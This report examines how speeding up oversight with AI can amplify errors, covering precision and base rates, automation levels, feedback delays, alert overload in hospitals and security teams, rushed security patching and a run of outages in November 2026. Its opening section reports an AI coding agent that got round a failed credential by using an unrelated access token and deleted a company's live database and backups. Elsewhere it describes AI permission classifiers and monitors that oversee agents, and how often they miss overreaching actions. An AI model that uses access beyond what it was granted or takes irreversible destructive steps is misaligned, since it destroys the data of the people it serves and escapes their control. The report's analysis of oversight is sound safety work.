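# When faster AI-assisted oversight makes errors worse, and what should be in place before it is automated

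## How oversight works and which parts of it AI now speeds up

Overseeing a system means watching what it does, judging it, and stopping or correcting it when needed. Banks oversee payments, air traffic controllers oversee flight paths, and companies that run AI systems oversee their models. Most of this work used to depend on human attention, which is slow and expensive. Software took over parts of it decades ago, and AI models now also read logs, rank warnings, approve or refuse actions, and carry out repairs, often within seconds. Faster oversight is usually better. This report is about the exceptions, which are easier to find when the work is divided into its parts.

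### Five steps and one deleted database

A person or a software system has to detect a possible problem, triage it (rank its urgency against other problems), decide what to do, act, and check the result. In practice these steps overlap, and one piece of software may perform several at once.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, meaning that it ran commands itself instead of only suggesting them. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when a credential did not match. The agent looked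 for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The token allowed any operation, including deletion. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the command, a single request to delete one storage volume. That volume held both the live database and its backups, and Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

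Suppose somebody had been overseeing the agent just before it sent the request. Detecting the problem would mean noticing that one command, in a long run of harmless ones, destroys data. Triage would put that command ahead of the file edits and searches around it. The decision (let it run, refuse it, or ask Crane) would depend only on whether the volume belonged to the practice area or the live system. Acting would mean refusing the command and perhaps also cancelling the token. Afterwards, somebody would have to confirm that the database was still there and that the refusal had not broken any legitimate work.

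No person can do all that in nine seconds without warning, so either an automatic check or an enforced delay has to be in place beforehand. Railway's programming interface had no delay. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that a deletion sent through the interface ran at once with no way to undo it, while the same deletion made by hand in Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. A Railway employee explained this difference publicly in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), when another customer asked for help with a volume lost on 13 April. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour window to the interface.

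Similar incidents have occurred outside PocketOS. Three months after that case, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described how the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and how backups saved only part of the data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions attempted changes to a live database among the entries in the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic calls one kind of error an "honest mistake", in which the agent misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything an action could affect if it turns out to be wrong.

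### How to count a check's mistakes

A check that sorts cases into harmful and harmless has a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, and a false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through. Lowering one usually raises the other, because a stricter check misses fewer harmful cases but flags more harmless ones. Anthropic's check on its coding agents addresses this with two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second is slower, uses written reasoning, and reviews only what the first flagged. This removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

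Neither rate tells the person who receives a warning how far to believe it. That depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are among everything checked. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false negative rate (the misses) and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

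The numerator is the share of all cases that are harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If it runs on 10,000 commands, 10 of which are harmful, it catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless commands, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or roughly 8%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 commands were harmful, the same check would flag 900 of them along with 90 harmless ones, and its precision would be 91%. The check's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the first case the person reading its warnings sees about eleven false ones for every true one, and may well stop reading them.

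A British immigration scandal shows what happens when nobody does this calculation. According to Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to look for people who had paid someone else to sit the English test required for their British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Even on the generous assumption that half of all candidates had cheated and the software caught every one, it would have flagged 94% of the honest candidates, and only about half of its flags would have been right. Humans reviewed the flags at the decision step, where two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They still confirmed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the list. Hoffmann attributes this to people's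 tendency to trust machine output and to stay close to the first answer they see. She adds that such a bias is hard to spot in single decisions and becomes visible only when someone examines many of them together, which is the purpose of the fifth step.

### Speed and volume

People often say that AI makes a process faster when they mean either higher speed, where each case takes less time, or higher volume, where more cases are handled per hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each command handles 120 an hour. A thousand copies of an AI model, each also taking 30 seconds, handle 120,000 an hour, which raises the volume but not the speed.

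Speed mattered for PocketOS because a correct verdict in the tenth second would have come too late. Volume has more effect on the total number of mistakes. If almost all commands are harmless and the false positive rate is 1%, the lone reviewer wrongly flags about one command an hour, while the thousand copies wrongly flag about 1,200. Whoever performs the next step must then handle those 1,200 flags, and may be no faster than before.

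Human reviewers can also check only so much, and they tend to pay less attention when there is too much to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user's permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Most commands deserve approval, so the 93% rate alone does not prove inattention, but it suggests that users could easily miss a bad command among many good ones.

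### From analysing to acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives researchers who study how people work with machines a standard way to describe which parts of a job a machine has taken over. It divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A hospital might fully automate diagnosis but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted a principled basis for such choices because they believed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it.

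The four functions match the first four steps of oversight fairly well. The last step has no function of its own in the scheme, where it would count as a new round of gathering information, and that may be one reason why designers forget it. For an agent that is about to delete a database, the range looks like this:

| Step of oversight | Function in the scheme | Little automation | Full automation |
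|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Gathering information | A person reads through the agent's command log | Software scans every command as the agent issues it |
| Triage | Analysing | A person picks out the commands that look risky | Software scores and ranks every command |
| Decide | Choosing an action | A person chooses, perhaps from options that software offers | Software chooses to allow or refuse |
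| Act | Carrying it out | A person cancels the command | Software blocks the command before it runs |
| Check the result | None of its own | A person confirms that the database is intact | Software tests the database after every change |

The line between the second row and the third matters most, because a person can overrule a wrong analysis before it does any damage. Suppose the overseeing software mistakes the live volume for a practice copy. If it only analyses, Crane sees the wrong label on his screen and has a chance to catch the mistake. If it also decides and acts, it lets the command through, and he finds out only once the database is gone.

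Experimental evidence suggests that people also get worse at stepping in once a machine acts for them. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students run a simulated air traffic control desk. For half of them, software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged whether the two would come too close and, if so, moved one. For the other half, the software ordered one of the aircraft to climb. In both groups the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students whose software acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the missed conflicts.

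The result has limits. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and the students who made their own judgements raised more false alarms. The software failed only by doing nothing, so the experiment did not test how people cope when it does something wrong. Still, Griffiths and colleagues link their finding to earlier research in which more automation tends to lighten the load and improve routine work but worsen people's grasp of the situation and their recovery after a failure. Some researchers do not trust this pattern outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may fit operators in complex workplaces poorly, so the scheme is safer to use for describing automation than for predicting its effects.

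Hoffmann distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes an active part in each decision, from a person "on the loop", who watches a system run by itself and is supposed to take over if it fails. Drivers of partly automated cars are on the loop. American safety investigators found many crashes in which the car had handed control back less than one second before impact. Each of those cars formally had a human overseer, but that is too little time for anyone to avoid a crash.

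### Where AI already oversees AI

By late 2026 AI systems take part in the oversight of other AI systems in roughly four forms:

- A permission classifier is an AI model that decides whether an agent's next action may run, and the one that Anthropic built for Claude Code still let through 17% of the overreaching actions in a small test set drawn from real sessions.
- Transcript monitors read the record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning where that is available, and look for signs of misbehaviour that no single action would reveal.
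- Automated test suites put a model through situations that other AI models have helped to write, to find out how it behaves before many people depend on it.
- AI-written research supplies experiments and analysis for a safety assessment, an overall judgement from all the evidence of how likely a system is to be safe.

These forms cover different steps. Monitors and test suites mostly detect and sort problems, and people can still decide what to do about the findings. A permission classifier also acts on what it detects. When it refuses a command, the agent receives the reason so that it can try something safer. Anthropic brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so a command that the classifier wrongly allows runs without human review.

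Research for safety assessments is slower work, but it informs the far larger decision of whether to release a new model at all. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how this research might be automated. At an early stage, AI agents build test environments and monitor outputs, while people set the direction and put the assessment together. Later, the agents increasingly write the assessment too, and people act more like a funding body reading the results of a grant. The agents would then gradually move from doing the analysis to making the decision, without anyone having chosen when to hand it over.

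There is a clear case for speeding up each of these steps, because the systems under oversight are fast and produce more than people can read. But each step feeds the next, so errors in a faster step carry over. When does speeding up one of these steps leave people less safe than before?

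## What it means for speed to amplify an error

Faster oversight leaves people less safe when it adds more harm than it prevents. Much of the added harm comes from error amplification, which is an increase in the total harm an existing flaw does because people run the flawed process faster. "Faster" here covers both speed and volume. Estimating amplification means comparing the harm the flawed process did with the harm it would have done at its old pace. Without this comparison, it is easy to blame speed for failures that would have happened anyway.

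Google's *Emergency Response* describes an error that automation amplified. During a routine test, Google's automation received two requests to shut down the same group of servers, which the company was about to retire. On the second request, the software looked up which machines to erase, got an empty answer, and passed it to a database that treated "none" as "all". The software then began wiping the disks of machines at small sites around the world, and erased a large number of them within an hour. Engineers needed three days to restore most of the capacity. The flaw was a missing check on the list. A technician working by hand from the same list would have made the same mistake, but would probably have erased only a few racks before somebody called to ask what was happening. Elsewhere Google calls automation a "force multiplier" and warns that multiplying force does not make it more accurate.

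Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use "error amplification" differently in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, to describe mistakes spreading through a team of AI agents. They measured a factor of 17.2 for agents that worked independently and 4.4 where a central coordinator checked the work. This factor depends on how the agents are connected, so even a slow team could have a high one.

### A simple model of the harm

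The following formula is only an illustration, but it shows where speed enters:

harm = actions per hour × share wrong × hours until somebody stops the fault × cost per wrong action × share that nobody can undo

Suppose a process takes 50 actions an hour, gets 2% of them wrong, and runs for 8 hours before somebody notices and stops it. It makes 50 × 0.02 × 8 = 8 wrong actions. At 5,000 actions an hour, it makes 800. If each wrong action costs $100 and a quarter of them can't be undone, the lasting harm rises from $200 to $20,000. To keep the total at 8 wrong actions, somebody would have to stop the faster process in just under 5 minutes.

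Scharre (2016) used a similar idea in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* to compare weapons that select their own targets with weapons that wait for a person's approval. He says a system's "damage potential" depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs between failing and being corrected. A weapon that stops for approval after each shot can make one mistake before a person can intervene. Without that pause, in the worst case, it could keep hitting the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

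Speeding up a process sometimes shortens the time it takes to notice an error, without any extra effort. Suppose a manager stops the process at the eighth complaint, and each wrong action draws a complaint instantly. A slow process and one a hundred times faster will both make eight wrong actions, because the fast one reaches the eighth complaint a hundred times sooner. But if each complaint takes an hour to arrive, the slow process makes one more wrong action while the eighth complaint is on its way, and the fast one makes 100 more. The delay adds little to the slow process's errors but causes most of the fast one's.

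Stopping an error also takes more than noticing it. Google's engineers received a warning soon after the erasing began, when the first small site went offline. They followed the normal procedure for a single failed site and sent its traffic elsewhere. They switched off the automation only when warnings came in from all over the world.

The last factor can reduce the harm almost to nothing. In another incident, Google had set up a large data store that did not use the first disk in each machine. A year later, new software treated an unused first disk as a sign that the whole machine was empty, and wiped all the data at once. Google had live copies elsewhere, so the data survived. But the formula understates the harm here because it counts a reversible mistake as harmless. Restoring the small sites after the other incident took several teams working in shifts across two continents.

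### Four effects of speed

In the formula a higher speed changes only the first factor. In practice it can change the others as well, and the remedies differ.

**More output can mean more errors even at the same error rate.** *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes written by AI agents. The agents that contributed more changes also introduced more of the awkward or potentially insecure code that the researchers later found, largely because they had changed more code rather than because their code was worse. Better training would help such an agent only if it lowered the error rate as fast as the volume grew.

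Speed can raise the share of errors that get past review, because reviewers who have to hurry may catch fewer of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives a condition for proper review: the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. At 30 seconds per item, one person can review 50 actions an hour in 25 minutes, while 5,000 an hour require about 42 people. If the employer does not hire them, the reviewers cannot give every item the time it needs. The paper gives the number of errors that get past review as *Vp*(1 − *d*), where *V* is the volume, *p* the chance that an item is wrong and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch. With 5,000 items an hour and 2% wrong, reviewers who catch 90% of errors let 10 an hour through. If haste lowers their catch rate to 50%, they let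 50 through.

The effect of haste on errors is less certain. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of bowel scans, compared radiologists' reading times with the number of polyps they found in 4,862 examinations. Slower readers found more, but a 16% longer reading time went with only a 1% higher detection rate, and slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) covers a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, in which speed appeared to matter less than other human and technical causes of error. Both results come from trained people doing their ordinary work, and the bowel scans took about half an hour each when the reader found nothing wrong, so they are weak evidence about someone with four seconds per item. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) predicts that when decisions arrive far faster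 than people can verify them, approval becomes a formality and reviewers rely on indirect signs that all is well.

**Errors that take longer to notice.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. A better display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed, and a confident reviewer has less reason to look again. Fast automation can also disable the tools people need to notice errors. Google's shutdown software took down the monitoring for the small sites along with the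 machines, and engineers had to restore it before they could assess the damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may outpace their human overseers long before any particular failure reveals it.

In a feedback loop, an action changes the information on which the next action depends. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted one error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and tracked how many other agents adopted it. The more agents repeated the error to another agent, the more likely that agent was to accept it and pass it on, so each adoption made the next more likely. Automated actions also set off further automated actions in the 2010 US stock market flash crash and the 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

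The first three effects change how many errors there are or how long they last. Feedback can do damage when the latest reading is out of date, even if every action is a sensible response to that reading.

### Corrections based on old readings

Suppose software keeps a website supplied with servers. Let *x* be the shortage, so that a negative *x* means too many servers, and let *t* count the software's decisions. At each step the software corrects a fixed fraction *k* of the shortage it sees, but its reading is *d* steps old:

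*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*)

With a current reading (*d* = 0), the shortage shrinks to zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. At *k* = 1 the software removes it in a single step. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but by less each time, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the one before. Older readings lower the limit. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, worked out the general condition, which Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, states and extends to pairs of linked quantities. In the notation used here, the process settles if and only if

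0 < *k* < 2 cos(*d*π / (2*d* + 1))

The upper limit is 2 for *d* = 0, 1 for *d* = 1 and about 0.618 for *d* = 2. Take *k* = 0.8, which lies below the first two limits and above the third. The website suddenly finds itself ten servers short, having had the right number until then:

| Step | Shortage, *d* = 0 | Shortage, *d* = 1 | Shortage, *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
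| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

In the last column, the website is only two servers short by step 3. But the software's readings for the next two decisions still show a shortage of ten, so it adds eight servers twice more and ends up with 14 too many. It then removes too many, and by step 10 the shortage is twice as large as at the start. With *d* = 1 the software also overshoots, but the swings get smaller.

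Acting faster can cause trouble because the delay *d* is measured in steps rather than minutes. Suppose the readings are always ten minutes old. Software that acts every ten minutes has *d* = 1 and eventually settles. If it acts every five minutes instead, *d* becomes 2 and the swings grow, even though the readings are no older and each correction is no stronger. At one action a minute, *d* is 10 and the limit on *k* falls to about 0.15.

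Acting often is safe if each correction is small enough. For long delays, the limit on each correction, as a fraction of the deviation, is close to π / (2*d* + 1), so the corrections made within one delay can safely total up to roughly one and a half times the deviation, however the software divides them. An organisation that acts more often therefore has to weaken each action or speed up its measurements to match.

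Cloud companies build this caution into their products. Huawei Cloud's *What Is a Cooldown Period?* explains that a new server takes two or three minutes to set up. Without a pause, the system would keep adding servers until the load fell, then remove some because the load was too low. AWS's *Scaling cooldowns for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* gives a default pause of 300 seconds, so that the effects of one change show before the next. AWS now recommends other scaling methods, which can add servers without that pause but give each new one time to warm up.

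AI agents can both act more often and lengthen the delay. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses agents that adjust or replace a machine's control rules. The time these agents spend reasoning, looking up information and calling other software can leave less room for error before the system becomes unstable. An agent that also switches between strategies may destabilise a system that could have tolerated either the switching or the delay alone.

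Delay does not always do this. Nakata, Yatsuda and Ishiwata (2015), in *Visualisation of Stability Regions for Logistic Difference Equations with Multiple Delays*, studied a process that responds to a blend of new and old readings. Their formulas imply that giving a quarter of the weight to the previous reading, instead of using only the current one, raises the limit on the strength of correction from 2 to 4, so the old reading steadies the process. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies one method of adjusting how cautious an AI system's overseer should be. It proves that if feedback always arrives within a fixed number of rounds, the delay adds an error to the method's guarantee, but this error fades over the rounds. Whether a given oversight process can tolerate delay thus depends on its design and has to be checked.

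### The harm of responding late

The formula so far leaves out the main reason to speed up oversight, which is that problems do damage while they wait. A fair comparison adds a second term:

total harm = harm from wrong actions + harm from real problems that wait for a response

Speed is a net gain when it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first. In the earlier example, the faster process did $19,800 more harm through wrong actions. If it also prevented three hours of downtime, it would be worth using when an hour of downtime costs more than $6,600.

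Google had a clear case for automating the switch from a main copy to a standby in its advertising databases. Engineers took 30 to 90 minutes to do this by hand. After a move to shared machines, the company had to expect up to two switches a week for each database, or one to three hours of interruption. In 2009 Google automated the switch, which then took less than 30 seconds in 95% of cases. The task was narrow and well understood, and no human procedure could have been fast enough.

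Quick human action can also greatly limit the damage from an error. When a faulty settings change made Google's systems crash repeatedly around the world, the engineer who had released it saw colleagues complaining in a chat channel and reversed it within five minutes. Google admits that this was partly luck, since watching that channel was not a normal part of the job, and that the outage could otherwise have lasted much longer.

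The balance is harder to judge for unfamiliar problems. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about proposals to make AI agents the first responders to technical faults, accepts that agents will repair many faults. But it warns of the rare incident that is too complex for them, in which they keep trying and make matters worse before any person gets involved. The people who take over would then have to untangle both the original fault and everything the agents had done. This is a prediction, and a system that fails less often might be worth an occasional worse failure, but its average response time would not show how much worse those failures were.

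### Two hard cases

A fast process may be more accurate than the slow one it replaces and still make more mistakes, because it handles more cases. Suppose the old process handles 400 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 8 mistakes. The new process gets only 0.1% wrong, so at the same volume it would average 0.4 mistakes a day. But if it handles 5,000 cases an hour for 8 hours, it averages 40 mistakes, five times as many as the old process. The definition of error amplification separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of volume. Here, greater accuracy reduces the daily mistakes from 8 to 0.4, and greater volume then raises them to 40. To keep the daily number at 8, the new process's error rate would have to fall to 0.02%.

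Making more mistakes in total can be worth accepting if the extra cases needed attention. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, gave radiologists draft reports written by GPT-4, half of them with deliberate errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors, though a small pilot can easily miss a modest difference. If the error rate is unchanged, radiologists who use the saved time to read more scans produce about 32% more reports and 32% more errors, while those who go home early make no more errors than before. The increase counts as error amplification, but the additional patients may be much better off than if their scans had waited.

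By contrast, a slow process can have a flaw that lasts for years. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an everyday error rate of 3–5% among radiologists, which at 4% would mean about 40 million errors a year worldwide. Studies over about six decades have found high rates of disagreement between readings, although many of these disagreements are reasonable differences of opinion. Radiologists' errors do great harm, but harm that already occurs at the ordinary pace is not error amplification.

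A slow process can make more errors than a fast one if its flaw lasts longer. A process that makes one mistake an hour for ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, makes 20,000. The fast process in the first example made 800 before somebody stopped it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically pursued welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe, combined high volume with a flaw that lasted for years. Automation can also help end an old flaw. Google points out that engineers can correct a mistake in shared software once for everybody, whereas a large group of people doing the same job by hand may go on making it.

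## Findings that arrive faster than anyone can check them: alert storms and rushed patches

Speeding up detection alone can make oversight worse, even though finding a problem harms nobody by itself. If the later steps keep their old pace, findings pile up, and the people responsible either leave some unread or take less care over each to get through them all. Hospitals and security teams have struggled with unread warnings for years. Haste became a national worry in the United States in November 2026, when a string of outages hit banks, airlines and a classified intelligence network.

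### A million events a day

Suppose a company's security software checks a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers. As in the earlier check on an agent's commands, 1 event in 1,000 is a real threat, and the software misses 10% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones a day, so its precision is again about 8%. At five minutes per alarm, reading all 10,890 takes about 908 hours, or 114 people working eight-hour days. Suppose the company employs just enough people to read them all, and they recognise every true alarm they read.

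The company now buys faster software, which checks ten million events a day with the same error rates, but hires no more staff. The software raises 108,900 alarms. The staff can still read only 10,890, and if they pick them at random they find about 900 harmful events, as before. The other 98,010 alarms go unread, and about 8,100 of those are true. The company is no less safe than before, because it previously didn't check the extra nine million events at all.

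It does become less safe if the extra events are mostly harmless, which is likely if it was already watching its most exposed systems. Suppose they contain only 1,000 more harmful events:

| | Old software | Faster, same base rate | Faster, lower base rate | Faster, lower base rate, with automated triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
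| Harmful events | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True alarms sent to staff | 900 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 1,710 |
| False alarms sent to staff | 9,990 | 99,900 | 99,980 | 9,998 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 14.6% |
| Alarms read | 10,890 | 10,890 | 10,890 | 10,890 |
| Harmful events found | 900 | 900 | 193 | 1,591 |

In the third case, the software detects twice as many harmful events as the old version did, but the staff find fewer than a quarter as many because the new false alarms crowd out the true ones. Reading the alarms in order of arrival would not help for long, because the backlog would grow by about 90,900 alarms a day. After a week, a new alarm would wait 58 days to be read.

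The last column adds triage software that throws out 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones by mistake. The staff can then read almost everything that remains, and they find 1,591 harmful events. Equally fast triage may therefore solve the problem that fast detection creates, provided that it is accurate. In this example, it also leaves 90 true alarms a day that no person ever sees.

### Overload in hospitals, security teams and open-source projects

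An alert storm is a burst of warnings too large for the people or systems receiving them to examine. When the overload lasts, people start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue.

Some of the best measurements of alarm overload come from intensive care units. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but staff heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

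These numbers measure the load but not its effect on nurses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) looked for that effect by filming nurses at a children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action. Fatigue would explain this, but so would a busy shift, since a nurse with many alarms probably has many other tasks too.

Security teams have a similar problem with a different cause. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 analysts who handle security alarms and interviewed 21. The analysts complained of very many false alarms, but much of what they called false was a correct detection of something harmless. For example, a login from abroad at three in the morning is unusual, but an analyst who knows that the employee is travelling can dismiss it at once. A more sensitive detector would not reduce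 alarms of this kind, because it would still lack information about the employee.

Triage software can learn some of this context from analysts' past decisions. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) tested such a system, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage*, in a working security centre. Over six months it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. This is good evidence that AI can reduce analysts' workload in practice. But if tired analysts had been dismissing a certain kind of real attack, the system could learn to dismiss it too, and an error rate based on the same analysts' judgements would not show the mistake.

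Open-source software projects, many of them run by a few volunteers, face a flood of security reports from outside, since anyone can submit one. AI lets people write these reports with almost no effort, but a maintainer may still need hours to establish that one is nonsense. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. Curl runs on billions of devices. By his account, more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than twenty. Without the rewards, people have less reason to send in guesses, but skilled researchers also have less reason to look for flaws.

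AI tools can also produce good reports. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of problems he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Stenberg praised this work even as he complained about other AI-generated reports. Accurate reports don't waste maintainers' reading time, but maintainers still have to fix each problem, and by 2026 AI models were producing accurate findings by the thousand.

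### More repairs and less time to test them

A patch is a change to software that closes a security flaw. Installing one always carries some risk, because other software may depend on the behaviour it changes. Careful organisations therefore test patches first, or wait. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) says that when he ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, he let patches "bake in" while other organisations installed them and found out whether they broke anything. He believes that waiting like this is now too risky for anyone.

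The number of repairs has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, 2026). Bank of America put 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to work on flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos and other advanced AI models had found (PYMNTS, *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The bank spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such work (Colliander, *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter*, 2026).

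Deadlines have also shortened. Months before the outages, people familiar with the banks' work warned that some were patching within days flaws that might once have waited weeks, and they expected banks to take systems offline more often as a result. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reported the warning, and also that Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws ranked only low to moderate.

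Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that AI tools were finding flaws so fast that the company felt forced to deploy fixes at once, without the testing and care it once gave them (Barmann, 2026, *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*). Companies used to install patches on weekend nights, when few people were online. Many now install them midweek, so a failed patch disrupts more people.

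Organisations have good reasons to patch quickly. In October, AI helped to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch at once or go offline, and Goldstein notes that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. A patch can also help attackers. Google has warned that hackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it closes and then attack anyone who has not installed it, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The article also quotes the security professor Justin Cappos, who thinks that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If he is right, finding and attacking flaws has sped up more than repairing them.

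Failures become more frequent when an organisation installs more patches and tests them less. Suppose that 1 patch in 500 breaks something important. An organisation that installs 170 patches a month can expect one such failure about every three months, while one that installs 1,400 can expect nearly three a month. If the second organisation also skips tests and the risk per patch doubles, it can expect between five and six a month. The number of fixes in Microsoft's updates can't be converted directly into a number of failures in this way, because a company installs many of those fixes in a single bundle and doesn't use all the products they apply to.

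### The outages of November 2026

Six large organisations had serious technical failures between 12 and 17 November. Their own explanations differ a great deal, as do the grounds for blaming rushed security patches:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause the organisation gave | Grounds for blaming rushed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A hidden defect that appeared under heavy load | None; Microsoft says that AI did not cause the outage |
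| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Aircraft communications and radar data | A flood of network traffic that upset older equipment | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and access to accounts | A software bug | Statements by a senator's office and unnamed sources |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Pilots' software, for 30 minutes | A technology problem | None |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update | None; Apple has not given the purpose of the update |
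| 17 November | NSA | A classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance | A public statement by the director of national intelligence |

The NSA mentioned only maintenance in its statement on the outage, quoted by Tucker and Toropin (2026) in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching that followed the PHP alert, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies and spoke under his own name, which makes this the best-supported link between an AI-found flaw and an outage. His account is also consistent with the agency's, because organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. It does not establish whether the patch itself was faulty or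 an old system failed to restart.

Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked botched patches to both the NSA's failure and the banking outages. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages that week. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed sources, similarly reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the fixes had overwhelmed their systems. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a congressional official who said that organisations were pushing through more patches than "the system was designed for".

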